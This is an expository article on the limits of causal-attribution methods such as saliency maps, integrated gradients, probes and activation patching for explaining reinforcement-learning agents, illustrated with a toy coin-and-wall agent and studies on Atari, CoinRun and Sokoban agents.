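# Limitations of Causal-Attribution Methods for Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

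## Agents, their internal activations and what it means to attribute behaviour to a cause

Attribution methods explain what a trained neural network does by assigning its output, or some pattern in its behaviour, to causes. A cause may be a part of the input, a component inside the network, or a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and language models, then applied them to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. These agents include game-playing programs, some robot controllers and many current language models. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the approach "direct interpretability" because the analyst studies the trained network itself instead of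 building a simpler one to stand in for it.

Unlike an image classifier, which labels each image separately, an agent changes what it observes next by acting. An explanation can therefore be right about a single move but a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in the rest of the game or on an untested level. Much of the trouble with attribution comes from explanations that claim more than the measurements establish.

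### A small agent

In a simple example game, an agent chooses once per round whether to jump or wait. A moving floor carries it towards whatever lies ahead, which may be a coin, a wall, a coin behind a wall, or nothing. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1. If no wall blocks the coin, the agent reaches it by waiting and would miss it by jumping over it. If a wall stands in front of the coin, the agent must jump to reach it.

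An agent's policy is a function that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Many agents also have a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the present state. Training uses this estimate to measure whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, actions come from the policy alone.

Write c = 1 if a coin is in view and c = 0 if not, and write w in the same way for the wall. The network first computes two intermediate numbers:

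a = c

b = max(0, 2c + 2w − 3)

From these it computes its two outputs:

P(jump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6b − 3

V = 0.95a

The number z is a logit, the raw score that the last step squeezes into a probability. There are only four possible observations.

| Coin | Wall | (a, b) | P(jump) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |
| no | yes | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |
| yes | no | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
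| yes | yes | (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The numbers a and b are the network's activations. A real network has thousands or millions of them, arranged in layers, and we can treat one layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per activation. A direction is a vector in that space proposed to represent a concept. Here the direction (1, 0) represents only the coin. In large networks a concept rarely has its own unit, so researchers look for directions that combine many units.

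### Saliency and integrated gradients

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive. Gradient saliency takes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of an output f with respect to each input xᵢ, usually a pixel. When the coin and the wall are both in view, the derivative of the small agent's logit is 12 with respect to each. When only the coin is in view, both derivatives are 0, because b is zero and stays zero when either input changes slightly.

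Perturbation saliency makes a larger change and records what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small round patch of the current frame around the pixel (i, j), run the network on the altered frame, and score the patch by

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original sequence of frames, I′ is the same sequence with the blur in its latest frame, and π stands for the vector of action logits. The same formula with V in place of π gives a map for the value function. They blur the patch because the obvious alternative, a grey square, brings colours and edges of its own into the picture. In the small agent, deleting the coin from the last row of the table takes the logit from 3 to −3, which gives a score of ½ · 6² = 18. Deleting the wall gives 18 as well. People have often read more into such maps than sensitivity.

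The plain gradient has a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the analyst wants to explain, such as a black image. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

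IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The components sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so they divide the change in output exactly. In the example above, x receives the full 1.

For the small agent with coin and wall in view and an empty scene as the baseline, the line runs through the points (α, α). The unit b stays at zero until α reaches 3/4, after which each derivative is 12, so each input receives 12 × 1/4 = 3. The two shares add up to 6, the total change in the logit. The three methods therefore give different numbers for the coin, all correct. Its gradient of 12 is the rate at which the logit changes with the coin input. Deleting the coin changes the logit by 6. Integrated gradients assigns the coin 3, its share of the total change from the baseline.

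The portion also depends on the baseline. If the line starts from a scene that already holds the coin, the wall receives all 6 and the coin nothing. This is a reasonable answer to "why did the agent jump here, when it waits for a coin on open floor?" but a poor one to "why did it jump at all?" Even with a fixed baseline, the division of credit depends partly on convention. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while a rival rule from the economics of cost-sharing divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

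An analyst can apply the same formula to a hidden layer by treating its activations as the input and a vector of zeros as the baseline. The formula then assigns shares to components of the network instead of pixels.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a linear model trained on labelled examples to read a concept off a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + β), where h is the vector of activations and W and β are the learned parameters. The function g is typically the identity when the concept is a number, and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, when it is a category. A probe on the small agent reads the coin perfectly, since a = c. No probe can read the wall in every round, because a wall without a coin and an empty floor both produce (0, 0). High accuracy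 means only that the information can be extracted from the activations.

The remaining methods change the activations while the network runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by putting some reference value in its place: zero, the component's average, or its value on another input. Barez and colleagues define the effect on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where S is the component and M is whatever measure of behaviour the analyst has chosen; averaging over many inputs gives the average intervention effect. With coin and wall in view and M as the probability of jumping, zeroing b has an effect of about 0.9. Zeroing a has an effect of 0 on the policy, although it takes the value from 0.95 to 0. Researchers can ablate a direction u in the same spirit, by subtracting the part of h that lies along it: h − (h·u / ‖u‖²) u.

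Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this an interchange intervention and explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network stores the sum of the first two at a certain location. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2, 3 but insert at that location the activations from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A failed prediction refutes the hypothesis, which makes patching a more specific test than ablation, where the only prediction is that something will get worse. In the small agent, inserting b from a round with coin and wall into a round with the wall alone raises the probability of jumping from 0.05 to 0.95.

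Steering adds a direction v to the activations, h + αv, with α setting the strength. The direction may be a probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. A variant that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use with a probe's weight vector p is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

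This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to α, and it leaves h unchanged if the reading is already that high. Steering the small agent by 1 along (0, 1) makes it jump when the floor is empty, while steering it along (1, 0) raises the value without changing the policy.

### Why an intervention differs from an observation

Watching an agent play can show that it did Y when X was present, but not whether the cause was X or something that regularly occurs with X. An intervention sets X directly, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. This is written do(X = x), and in a model made of equations it means replacing the equation that determines X with X = x.

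*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lies at the left or the right end, and the floor is grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, and agent B trained in all four combinations. When the experimenters only observe the agents in mazes where the match holds, both go left with probability 0.996 if the pill is on the left. When the experimenters instead set the pill's position without regard to the floor, agent B still goes left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but agent A does so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor.

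The two probabilities come from nearly identical sums over floor types f:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) · P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) · P(f)

Only the last factor differs. The observational sum weights each floor by how often it appears with a pill on the left, while the interventional sum weights it by how common it is overall. The interventional sum also requires the agent's behaviour on a pairing of floor and pill that never occurs in the observed mazes, so observing more of those mazes would not reveal it.

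The causal effect of a variable X on an outcome Y is the difference in the expected outcome between setting X to one value and setting it to another:

effect = E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]

The size of an effect is therefore defined only once we choose the outcome, the two values to compare and the set of situations to average over. For the same network, the coin's effect on the small agent's probability of jumping is about 0.9 with a wall in view and 0 without one. If walls appear in one round out of ten, independently of coins, the average effect is about 0.09.

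A neural network is an unusually good subject for this kind of experiment if the researcher has access to its internals. Geiger and colleagues point out that it is a closed system in which every variable can be inspected and controlled, so the hidden factors that complicate causal inference in medicine or economics do not arise inside it. They can still arise in the game around it, as the floor in the maze did. Gradients also measure causal effects, though only those of very small changes. Geiger and colleagues interpret integrated gradients as the average effect of slightly changing one input feature at each point on the path from the baseline to the actual input, multiplied by that feature's total change. Saliency therefore measures more than correlation, but the changes whose effects it measures may not be the ones the reader of the map has in mind.

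### Encoding, use and explanation

Papers about what an agent has learned tend to conflate three claims: that the network encodes X, that it uses X to choose a particular action, and that X explains the agent's behaviour in general. Each claim needs different evidence. A probe can support the first. The second requires evidence that intervening on X, or on the activations that carry it, changes the action. The third requires evidence that the same dependence holds across the situations the claim covers, including some that the agent did not encounter in training.

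When the small agent meets a coin on open floor, its network encodes the coin, since a = 1 and a probe detects the coin without error. But the probability of jumping stays at 0.05 if we remove the coin from the scene or set unit a to zero, so the network does not use the coin to choose its action. Unit a feeds the value function, which does not affect that choice. Attributing an agent's value to an input therefore does not establish that the input affects the agent's action.

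Geiger and colleagues build an even simpler example. Their network receives three numbers and computes three intermediate quantities: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output layer gives weight 1 to the sum of all three and weight 0 to the others. Probes recover the two ignored quantities perfectly, although neither affects the output. Barez and colleagues suggest that such unused information in a trained network might be left over from earlier processing. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) uses the term "functional encoding" only for an encoding that the model relies on. It tests a candidate encoding by removing it and checking whether performance drops on a task that requires the information.

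With the wall restored and the coin also in view, removing the coin lowers the probability of jumping from 0.95 to 0.05. The intervention is sound, but it shows only that the network uses the coin in this observation. "The agent jumps for coins" is a bad general account, because if walls are rare, the agent waits for nine coins out of ten. "The agent does whatever gets it the coin" is better and fits every row of the table, but it would fail at the first pit, since the network has no input for pits.

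Déletang and colleagues report the same gap in trained agents. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room. For one, the reward could be anywhere during training; for the other, it was always in the southern quadrant. When tested with the reward in the south, both collect it almost every time. When the experimenters move the reward, the agent with the broader training still succeeds in about 99 per cent of trials, while the other's success rate falls to 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. "It goes to the reward" fairly summarises what the second agent does in the south, although a habit of sweeping the southern corner might look much the same. The description is a poor summary of how that agent behaves across the whole room.

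A single number per cause also leaves out how the causes combine. In another of Geiger and colleagues' arithmetic networks, the inputs are 3, 4, 5 and 2, one unit holds 3 + 4, another holds 5 + 2, and the output is their sum, 14. Integrated gradients assign 7 to each unit. These values are correct, but they do not show which pair of inputs each unit depends on.

### The agents that researchers study

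Most of the experiments use a fairly small set of agents. Several play games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s home console, taking the pixels on the screen as input. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid to fill in its boxes while enemies patrol the same lines.

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms towards a coin at the far end, which is its only reward. The maze agent is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes.

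Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues study a recurrent agent, which carries activations forward from one move to the next. It passes them through its three layers three times before each move.

Robot policies turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements of an arm or a body. Language models trained by reinforcement learning fit the same description, though less obviously. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the reward is usually a score for the finished answer.

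## Saliency maps: important pixels and the reasons for an action

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) describes saliency maps as the most common way of explaining agents that act on images. A map shows only how sensitive the agent's output is to each part of the image. People usually consult one to learn why the agent acted as it did, but inferring the reason from this sensitivity requires several further assumptions.

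### Three ways to make a map

Many game-playing agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. They choose the action with the highest Q-value, without a separate policy network. A saliency map for such an agent shows how Q responds to changes in the frame.

The cheapest kind of map is gradient saliency applied to Q, also called Jacobian saliency after the table of derivatives that it uses. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain it as a linear approximation. Close to the current frame s₀,

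Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

and the size of each entry of w sets the brightness of one pixel. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole map, but the result is often hard to read. In a frame from Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent was about to go right, the map gave some idea of which region mattered but not which objects.

Greydanus and colleagues alter each frame using the formula I′ = (1 − M)·I + M·A, where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and the mask M is largest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position less certain. They score every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 runs of the network, then enlarge the result to full size and colour it blue for the policy and red for the value function.

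Iyer and colleagues preferred to work with whole objects. They find each object by sliding a template over the frame, paint over it in the background colour, and record

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. In a test of whether people could use these maps, 40 participants watched short clips of play, each followed by three frames of maps, and judged whether the maps came from the same clip. In half the cases they did. Participants answered correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

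### From a bright patch to a reason

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, their maps showed very little saliency outside the agent's own paddle, even on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves that worked against this opponent. That may be right, but the agent carries a memory from frame to frame and the blur alters only the latest frame, so the ball would also look unimportant if the memory already held its path.

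Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps. Starting from 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the salient region to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of these, the evidence was more saliency samples from further runs of the game. None of the 21 claims based on Jacobian maps had further experimental evidence.

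One claim is that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest shoots a diver it has "misunderstood as an enemy". Another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove either claim. A third comes from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced a network with one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action, meaning how much better that action is than the alternatives. In a driving game, the Jacobian map of the advantage stream lit up only when cars were immediately in front. The paper's explanation, "so as to avoid collisions", goes beyond describing the map by adding a purpose.

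Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims based on saliency maps: concept X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B. This inference needs at least four premises.

1. The map depends on what the network learned in training.
2. The output whose sensitivity the map measures is the one that decides the action.
3. The network responds to the salient pixels because they depict X, and would respond in the same way to X elsewhere on the screen.
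4. The network uses X in the way the explanation describes, and this use produces the behaviour.

### Maps of scrambled networks

The first premise is the easiest to test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. The parameter-randomisation test applies this reasoning to a large network by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards, and comparing the new maps with the original. A method whose maps stay the same cannot be showing what the network learned. Huber and colleagues report that some gradient-based and related methods failed this test on image classifiers.

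Huber and colleagues then applied the cumulative version to agents they had trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five kinds of perturbation map. Occlusion covers a small square with a solid colour, and the method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs a circle. RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and averages the results. LIME switches segments of the image on and off and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. SARFA measures a perturbation's effect on one chosen action relative to the others.

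Huber and colleagues used three similarity measures to compare the maps before and after randomisation. Pairs of pure-noise maps scored between 0.009 and 0.037 on average, so a clearly higher score indicates real resemblance. Most of the methods passed, depending on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests on classifiers. LIME scored high on the measure that compares edges, but probably only because its segment boundaries stay the same whatever the weights are.

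The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer, which influences the decision most directly. Replacing the blur with a black circle made little difference. The maps depended much more on those weights when Huber and colleagues kept the blur but scored each patch only by its effect on the chosen action.

Some algebra helps to explain this. Let h be the last hidden layer, Δh the change that a blur causes in it, and W the output weights. The original score is ½‖WΔh‖². If we replace W with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance σ², the expected score for n actions is ½nσ²‖Δh‖², which ranks patches only by how far blurring them moves the hidden layer. A trained W that scales Δh by roughly the same factor in most directions will give a similar ranking. The score for a single action is w·Δh, where w is that action's row of W. It can be positive,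 negative or zero for the same ‖Δh‖, so it changes much more when the weights change.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method works, and Huber and colleagues use it only to identify methods that do not work at all. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency maps for time series, cites Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data, and their warning against comparing methods on this test alone.

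### Good states and good actions

A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is in that state. Only the second part affects the choice, since raising every Q-value equally doesn't change which action is best. A saliency map of Q can therefore highlight pixels that strongly affect the agent's expected return but have no effect on which action it chooses.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from chess. The program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6 and traps the black queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes white's position so much worse that both the object maps and the blur-style maps mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing the pawn would improve a different move, bishop to b4.

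Their alternative is SARFA, short for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

An equal change to every Q-value cancels out, which takes care of the queen. SARFA then compares the relative standing of the remaining actions before and after the removal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It sets K = 1/(1 + D), so that K is small when the removal has mainly reshuffled the other moves, and combines the two:

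S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This lowers the score of the pawn.

The coin game from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent learns Q-values, and a lamp on the screen lights up in bonus rounds, when the agent receives 5 extra points whatever it does. Suppose also that Q(jump) = 5.9 and Q(wait) = 5.0 when the lamp, the coin and the wall are all in view. Removing only the lamp changes these values to 0.9 and 0. Removing only the wall changes them to 5.0 and 5.9, since jumping would then miss the coin. Removing only the coin makes both 5.0.

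| Object removed | Fall in Q(jump) | Score over all Q-values, ½‖ΔQ‖² | Fall in advantage of jumping | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5.0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Coin | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The advantage here is Q(jump) minus the average of the two Q-values. The first two measures rank the lamp as by far the most important object on the screen, although the agent would jump with or without it. The same problem can affect an agent with a separate policy output, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but produces a nonzero score under the measure of Greydanus and colleagues.

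Puri and colleagues tested their maps on 40 chess players, who each tried 15 puzzles. Without a map, players solved 57 per cent of the puzzles. SARFA maps raised this to 72 per cent, while the maps of Greydanus and colleagues lowered it to 41 per cent and those of Iyer and colleagues to 25 per cent. These results show that SARFA picks out pieces that matter to a human solver. As Huber and colleagues point out, they do not show whether the program's choice depended on those pieces. The decision to discount the pawn is also debatable. If removing it would have made bishop to b4 the better move, the pawn is part of the reason the program preferred b6.

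Huber and colleagues measured fidelity to the agent more directly. They began with a blank frame, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in the order a map ranked them, and recorded how quickly the agent's output recovered. A larger area under the resulting curve means the map had ranked the influential pixels near the top. They ran the test separately for the Q-value and the advantage. The table gives the average areas for two of the games with a black starting frame.

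| Map | Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | Frostbite, Q-value | Frostbite, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The results vary a lot from state to state, and LIME did best on most of the measures in Breakout. Still, the pattern in these two games is what we would expect from the lamp example, with occlusion finding what matters to the value of the state and SARFA finding what matters to the choice of action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to how the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted it.

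### Pixels and concepts

All these methods alter pixels, whereas the explanations are about objects such as balls, tunnels and enemies. Huber and colleagues' results show that the outcome depends heavily on how the pixels are altered. They tested occlusion maps for Ms. Pac-Man by uncovering pixels on either a black frame or a frame of random noise. When the maps were made with black squares, the area under the Q-value curve was 3.08 on the black frame and 0.54 on noise. With grey squares, it was 0.32 on the black frame and 2.98 on noise. Black is the game's background colour, so a black square deletes an object, while a grey one adds a new shape. A masked frame may also be unlike any frame the network was trained on.

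Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three kinds. A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game, as when the coin in the coin game is blurred. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept of interest intact. For example, shifting the coin and the wall together preserves the concept "a coin behind a wall". A "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also alters the concept under study. Moving only the wall, to see whether its position matters, is a fat-hand intervention if it puts the wall behind the coin, because the coin is then no longer behind the wall.

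Claims about concepts call for semantics-preserving tests. Atrey and colleagues ran such tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set every object's position. Their best-known example concerns Breakout, where strong players, human or machine, open a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces along the top of the wall. Greydanus and colleagues had reported that their agent took a single frame to enter or leave a "tunneling mode", and that once the tunnel's location became salient, it stayed salient until the tunnel was complete.

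The saliency map for Atrey and colleagues' agent also had a bright patch on the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the patch should follow the tunnel to a new place. To test this, they reflected the bricks from left to right, and then reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency pattern did not carry over in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and grew as it moved right. They repeated this test with the ball and paddle moved to the far left, and the saliency still depended heavily on location.

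This result rules out the explanation that the patch is bright because the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. Huber and colleagues add that when a hypothesis fails in this way, we cannot tell whether the map misrepresented the network or people misread the map.

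### Similar maps, different play

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation is that the agent uses the score as a guide to its route. The game is deterministic, so a given score could tell the agent how far it has got and which move comes next. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the number on the screen in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
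- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples of each and followed the first 1,000 steps. All four manipulations reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency was 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random numbers, 0.119 for the falling score and 0.041 for the fixed one. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The relationship is still weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than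 8 per cent of the variation.

The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score changed the agent's play. But the maps looked much the same whether these changes hurt play a little or a lot, so they could not show how the agent used the score. The score would be salient if the agent used a lookup table that pairs scores with moves, but also if it had a looser habit that goes wrong when the score is unusual.

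In their last test, Atrey and colleagues checked an impression from watching the maps, that enemies became more salient as they came closer to the player. This would suggest that the agent spots nearby enemies and avoids them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies, with no consistent sign. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blur maps, all five enemies were slightly more salient when nearer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Something else that varied with distance during play had presumably produced it.

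A map can also look reasonable when the explanation it suggests is wrong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that scored well at Pong and whose importance maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. Then they made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, and the agents could no longer catch the ball. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by copying the opponent's. A player who watches both the ball and the opponent would produce a similar map, and only hiding the opponent's paddle revealed how much the agents relied on it.

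### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Saliency maps can still be useful. Greydanus and colleagues tested theirs on a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control networks received random hints. The experimenters could not tell the two groups apart by how they played, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35 per cent correctly picked the control agent as the more robust. With maps added to the videos, 58 per cent did. However, hint pixels are an easy test because they stay in one place and have only one possible use.

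Saliency maps are also useful when an agent plays badly. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps for their Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no saliency on the ghosts. The maps did not establish the cause, but they prompted a check of the reward, which showed that the agents received no penalty for being caught.

Atrey and colleagues' survey includes an example of testing a hypothesis drawn from visualisations. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past it and repeated its old moves, which supported the hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps in this way, as an "exploratory tool", and then changing the game state to test the hypotheses they suggest. Experimenters who cannot alter the game itself can sometimes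 edit the image to the same effect. Checking for a correlation, as with the Amidar enemies, can also rule out a bad hypothesis before any experiment.

### Recent practice

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under saliency maps and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of their use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) still reads the maps in the older way. It follows the maps of an agent that steers an aircraft around a no-fly zone, and interprets them as the agent's changing priorities. It says that the maps from the first 140 steps show a balance between safety and reaching the goal, and that high saliency on the target near the end reflects the agent's "precision and intent". Such a map measures how strongly the output depends on the target's coordinates at that moment, and this dependence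 would be high for almost any agent that had to steer towards a target.

Other researchers use the maps for purposes other than explanation. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of the value function with respect to the image, keeps the highest-ranking pixels, masks the rest, and uses the result to guide what the network learns to represent. For this use, the maps only have to improve training, which researchers can check by measuring the agent's later performance.

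Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to what Atrey and colleagues asked for. They sum the saliency of each object's pixels, average over a fixed set of 50 frames, and track each object's share throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any shift in the shares must come from changes in the network's weights. They also repeat the main results with other saliency methods. They accept that the shares alone cannot establish what the policy uses, so they also test the agent's behaviour.

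Beylier and colleagues compared Breakout agents trained with four learning algorithms. The bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency in the two that learn Q-values, and about 20 per cent in the two that learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the others played as before. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The saliency shares therefore predicted which agents would fail and which colour change would make them fail. This does not show that the Q-learning agents have a concept of a brick, since a network that responded only to a particular colour in that part of the screen would fail in the same way.

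They also built a version of Pong with two balls and ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Some of these agents had trained with a second ball that earned them no reward. That ball still had some of the saliency, and the agents sometimes played it in the trials.

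In their last experiment, a simulated arm with 26 muscles presses whichever of four buttons a screen indicates. The agent receives a camera image and proprioception, the sense of where its own joints are. When the buttons were in fixed positions, most of the saliency fell on proprioception, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorised the movements. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). This fits their suspicion, but moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would be stronger evidence than comparing two differently trained groups. As long as the buttons stay still, either input gives the agent enough information to find them.

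## Correlated features: why credit cannot be divided from observation alone

The simulated arm with fixed buttons is one case of an ambiguity that arises whenever two input features always occur together. A network may rely on one of them, on both, or on some odd mixture, and its outputs on the observed data will be the same in each case.

To state this exactly, let c = 1 if a coin is in view and l = 1 if a long wall is in view, with 0 otherwise, and suppose that c = l in every observation. If a function V(c, l) fits the data, then so does

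V(c, l) + k(l − c)

for any number k, because the added term is always zero. Each choice of k gives the coin and the wall different weights. Collecting more observations of the same kind does not help, since c = l in those too.

### Coins and walls in CoinRun

Every standard CoinRun level ends with a coin beside a long wall. The value function here estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level. Suppose it should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It can do this by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall, or by adding 2 for one and nothing for the other.

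| Coin | Wall | c + l | 3c − l | 2c | 2l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The four functions agree on the first two rows, the only ones that occur in training. When a coin appears without a wall, the rise ranges from 0 to 3 points, depending on the function.

If the network has learned 3c − l, integrated gradients with an empty scene as the baseline assigns 3 points to the coin and −1 to the wall. These scores are accurate, since adding a wall lowers this network's output. But someone who sees the negative score would probably conclude that the agent treats walls as a bad sign, although it has only ever encountered this wall when it was about to succeed.

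Researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion steps and attributed its value function to the units of a hidden layer. As expected, coins mostly received positive credit and enemies negative credit. In one frame, however, the units that detect buzzsaws received positive credit at one position and negative credit right beside it. The researchers' best guess was that this was due to collinearity, which means that features vary together.

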